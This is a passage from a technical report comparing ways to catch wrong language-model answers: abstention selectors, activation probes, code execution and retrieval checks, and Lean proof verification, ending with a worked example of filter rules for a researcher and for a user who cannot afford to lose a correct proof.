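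The selector still withheld many correct answers. Without the adjustment, P(True) passed about 46 correct answers per 100 questions from the same candidates, so the selector must have withheld at least 19. On a second set of factual questions, 43 percent of the answers it showed were marked wrong, and it scored slightly below zero, the score of a system that never answers. Overly strict grading explains part of this, but correcting the grades of the answers that a person had reviewed did not bring the score above zero. The selector still ranked answers on this set better than P(True) did (AUROC 0.79 against 0.65), so a threshold set on similar questions might have worked better.

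Training the answering model to abstain was less successful. The best of four versions scored 0.009 points per trivia question, compared with 0.024 for the original filter and 0.042 for the selector. The training method compares several responses to the same question. If none of them is "I don't know", a larger penalty lowers every reward by the same amount, so the model does not learn to abstain more.

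### Reading activations with a probe

A probe on a model's activations needs very little computation, but the developer needs labelled answers to train it and access to the activations. Companies that sell closed models generally do not provide that access.

In the tests on company filings, Wang found that probes could detect some errors that voting cannot. When all eight samples agreed with the answer, probes had an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.77, while the best score from token probabilities or P(True) was 0.55 to 0.63. However, a probe trained on a copy of the model with random parameters still reached about 0.63 in a pilot test, using only surface features of the text. Another probe, which read the activations before the model began its answer, kept most of the advantage. Much of the signal may therefore reflect the difficulty of the question rather than a flaw in the answer.

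If reviewers checked the 20 percent of Qwen3-8B's answers that the probe rated worst, they would find 45 percent of the errors, compared with 37 percent if they used P(True). With the probe, about a third of the answers they checked would be correct, and about 21 percent of the unchecked answers would still be wrong.

Adding a second model helps detect self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues ran each answer through another model and trained a probe on that model's activations as well as the original model's. For Llama 3.1 8B's science answers, combining the two probes raised AUROC from 0.79 to 0.87. Some of the benefit probably comes from the second model's greater knowledge. In one test on answers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, a probe on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.87 alone and 0.88 when combined with the probe on the Qwen model.

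An open second model can also check a closed model's output, because it can read any text. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), probes on four open models detected claims unsupported by a supplied document with an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.89. Asking the same four models directly gave 0.42 to 0.73. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) found that probes trained to spot invented details in one model's text worked almost as well on text from others. Both studies concern unsupported or invented facts, which may be easier to detect this way than faulty reasoning.

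Probes transfer less reliably to new kinds of question. Wang's probes lost 0.07 to 0.16 of AUROC between two sets of financial questions. Kumaran and colleagues trained probes to predict Gemma's verdicts on its own answers. A probe trained on a sentence-comparison task worked well on trivia (0.93), but one trained on trivia was close to chance on sentence comparison (0.59). In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a Llama probe kept 81 percent of its advantage over always guessing the more common outcome, while Gemma and Qwen probes did worse than that guess on average.

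The results were better in *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), where a probe transferred well between school and olympiad mathematics, perhaps because the two sets have much in common. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), which covers eleven models, concludes that probes must be trained on several question sets together to transfer. A developer should therefore test a probe on the questions users will ask.

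### Running code and finding sources

External checks can catch errors that a model repeats no matter how many times it is asked. In *T1*, Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025) found that a 1-billion-parameter Llama model became much worse at checking sums as the number of terms grew, and that letting it write and run code prevented most of this decline. Their method first has the model turn a solution's calculations into code, then discards solutions whose results do not match the code's output. For factual questions, it retrieves documents and checks the claims against them. The model then scores the remaining answers. The small model did better on competition mathematics than an 8-billion-parameter one when it used this method to choose among several samples.

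Code can confirm the arithmetic in a solution without testing whether the calculation fits the question. In the speed question, for example, a program that averages 30 and 60 will approve the wrong answer. To catch the error, the model has to write a program that computes the journey time instead. Mistakes in the generated code can also make it reject correct solutions. Retrieval has similar limits, since a source may be outdated or may not mention a correct claim.

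### Formal proofs and the statements they prove

A proof checker such as Lean requires the claim and every step of its proof to be written in a formal language. It uses fixed rules to check that each step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results. If Lean accepts a complete proof that adds no unproved assumptions, the formal statement is proved, even if the model that wrote the proof is unreliable.

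Someone must still check that the formal statement matches the intended claim. For example, "the square root of 2 is irrational" means that no fraction squared equals 2. If the formal version covers only whole numbers, it is true and Lean will accept an easy proof of it, but that proof doesn't show that the square root of 2 is irrational. Conventions can cause subtler mismatches. Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers, so a formula with subtraction may not mean what a reader expects.

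Comparing statements is usually much less work than checking a long proof, although unfamiliar definitions can make it difficult. If the model that wrote the proof also translated the claim, it may have misread the problem both times, so a person who knows the subject should make the comparison. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman argues that a certificate is an unsatisfying substitute for mathematicians' own scrutiny. That concern remains even when the statements match.

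A filter that accepts only complete formal proofs holds back many correct results because no one has formalised them yet. It would have held back more than half of the results in OpenAI's October release, including many that are probably correct.

### Choosing a filter for two users

Suppose a model produces 200 candidate proofs, of which 10 are correct. Each of three checks passes 80 percent of correct proofs and 30 percent of wrong ones, independently of the other two.

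| Rule for keeping a proof | Correct proofs kept (of 10) | Wrong proofs kept (of 190) |
|---|---|---|
| It passes one chosen check | 8.0 | 57 |
| It passes all three | 5.1 | 5 |
| It passes at least one of the three | 9.9 | 125 |

A researcher who must not publish a false result should require all three checks, but about half of the ten surviving proofs would still be wrong. Real checks would probably do worse, because some flaws escape all of them. The researcher should therefore treat the ten as a shortlist and publish only those that have either a full expert review or a Lean proof whose formal statement an expert has compared with the claim. About half of the correct proofs are lost before that stage, and the researcher has to accept this to avoid publishing a false result.

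A user who must not lose a rare correct proof should keep any proof that passes at least one of the three checks. This removes 65 wrong proofs and gives each correct one less than a 1 percent chance of rejection, though the risk is higher if all three checks reject the same unusual but valid step. A selector or probe can then pick which of the remaining 135 proofs an expert reads first. The 65 rejected proofs are worth keeping in case none of the 135 holds up. When the candidates are short answers instead of proofs, this user should also avoid a majority vote, which would discard a correct answer that appeared only once.
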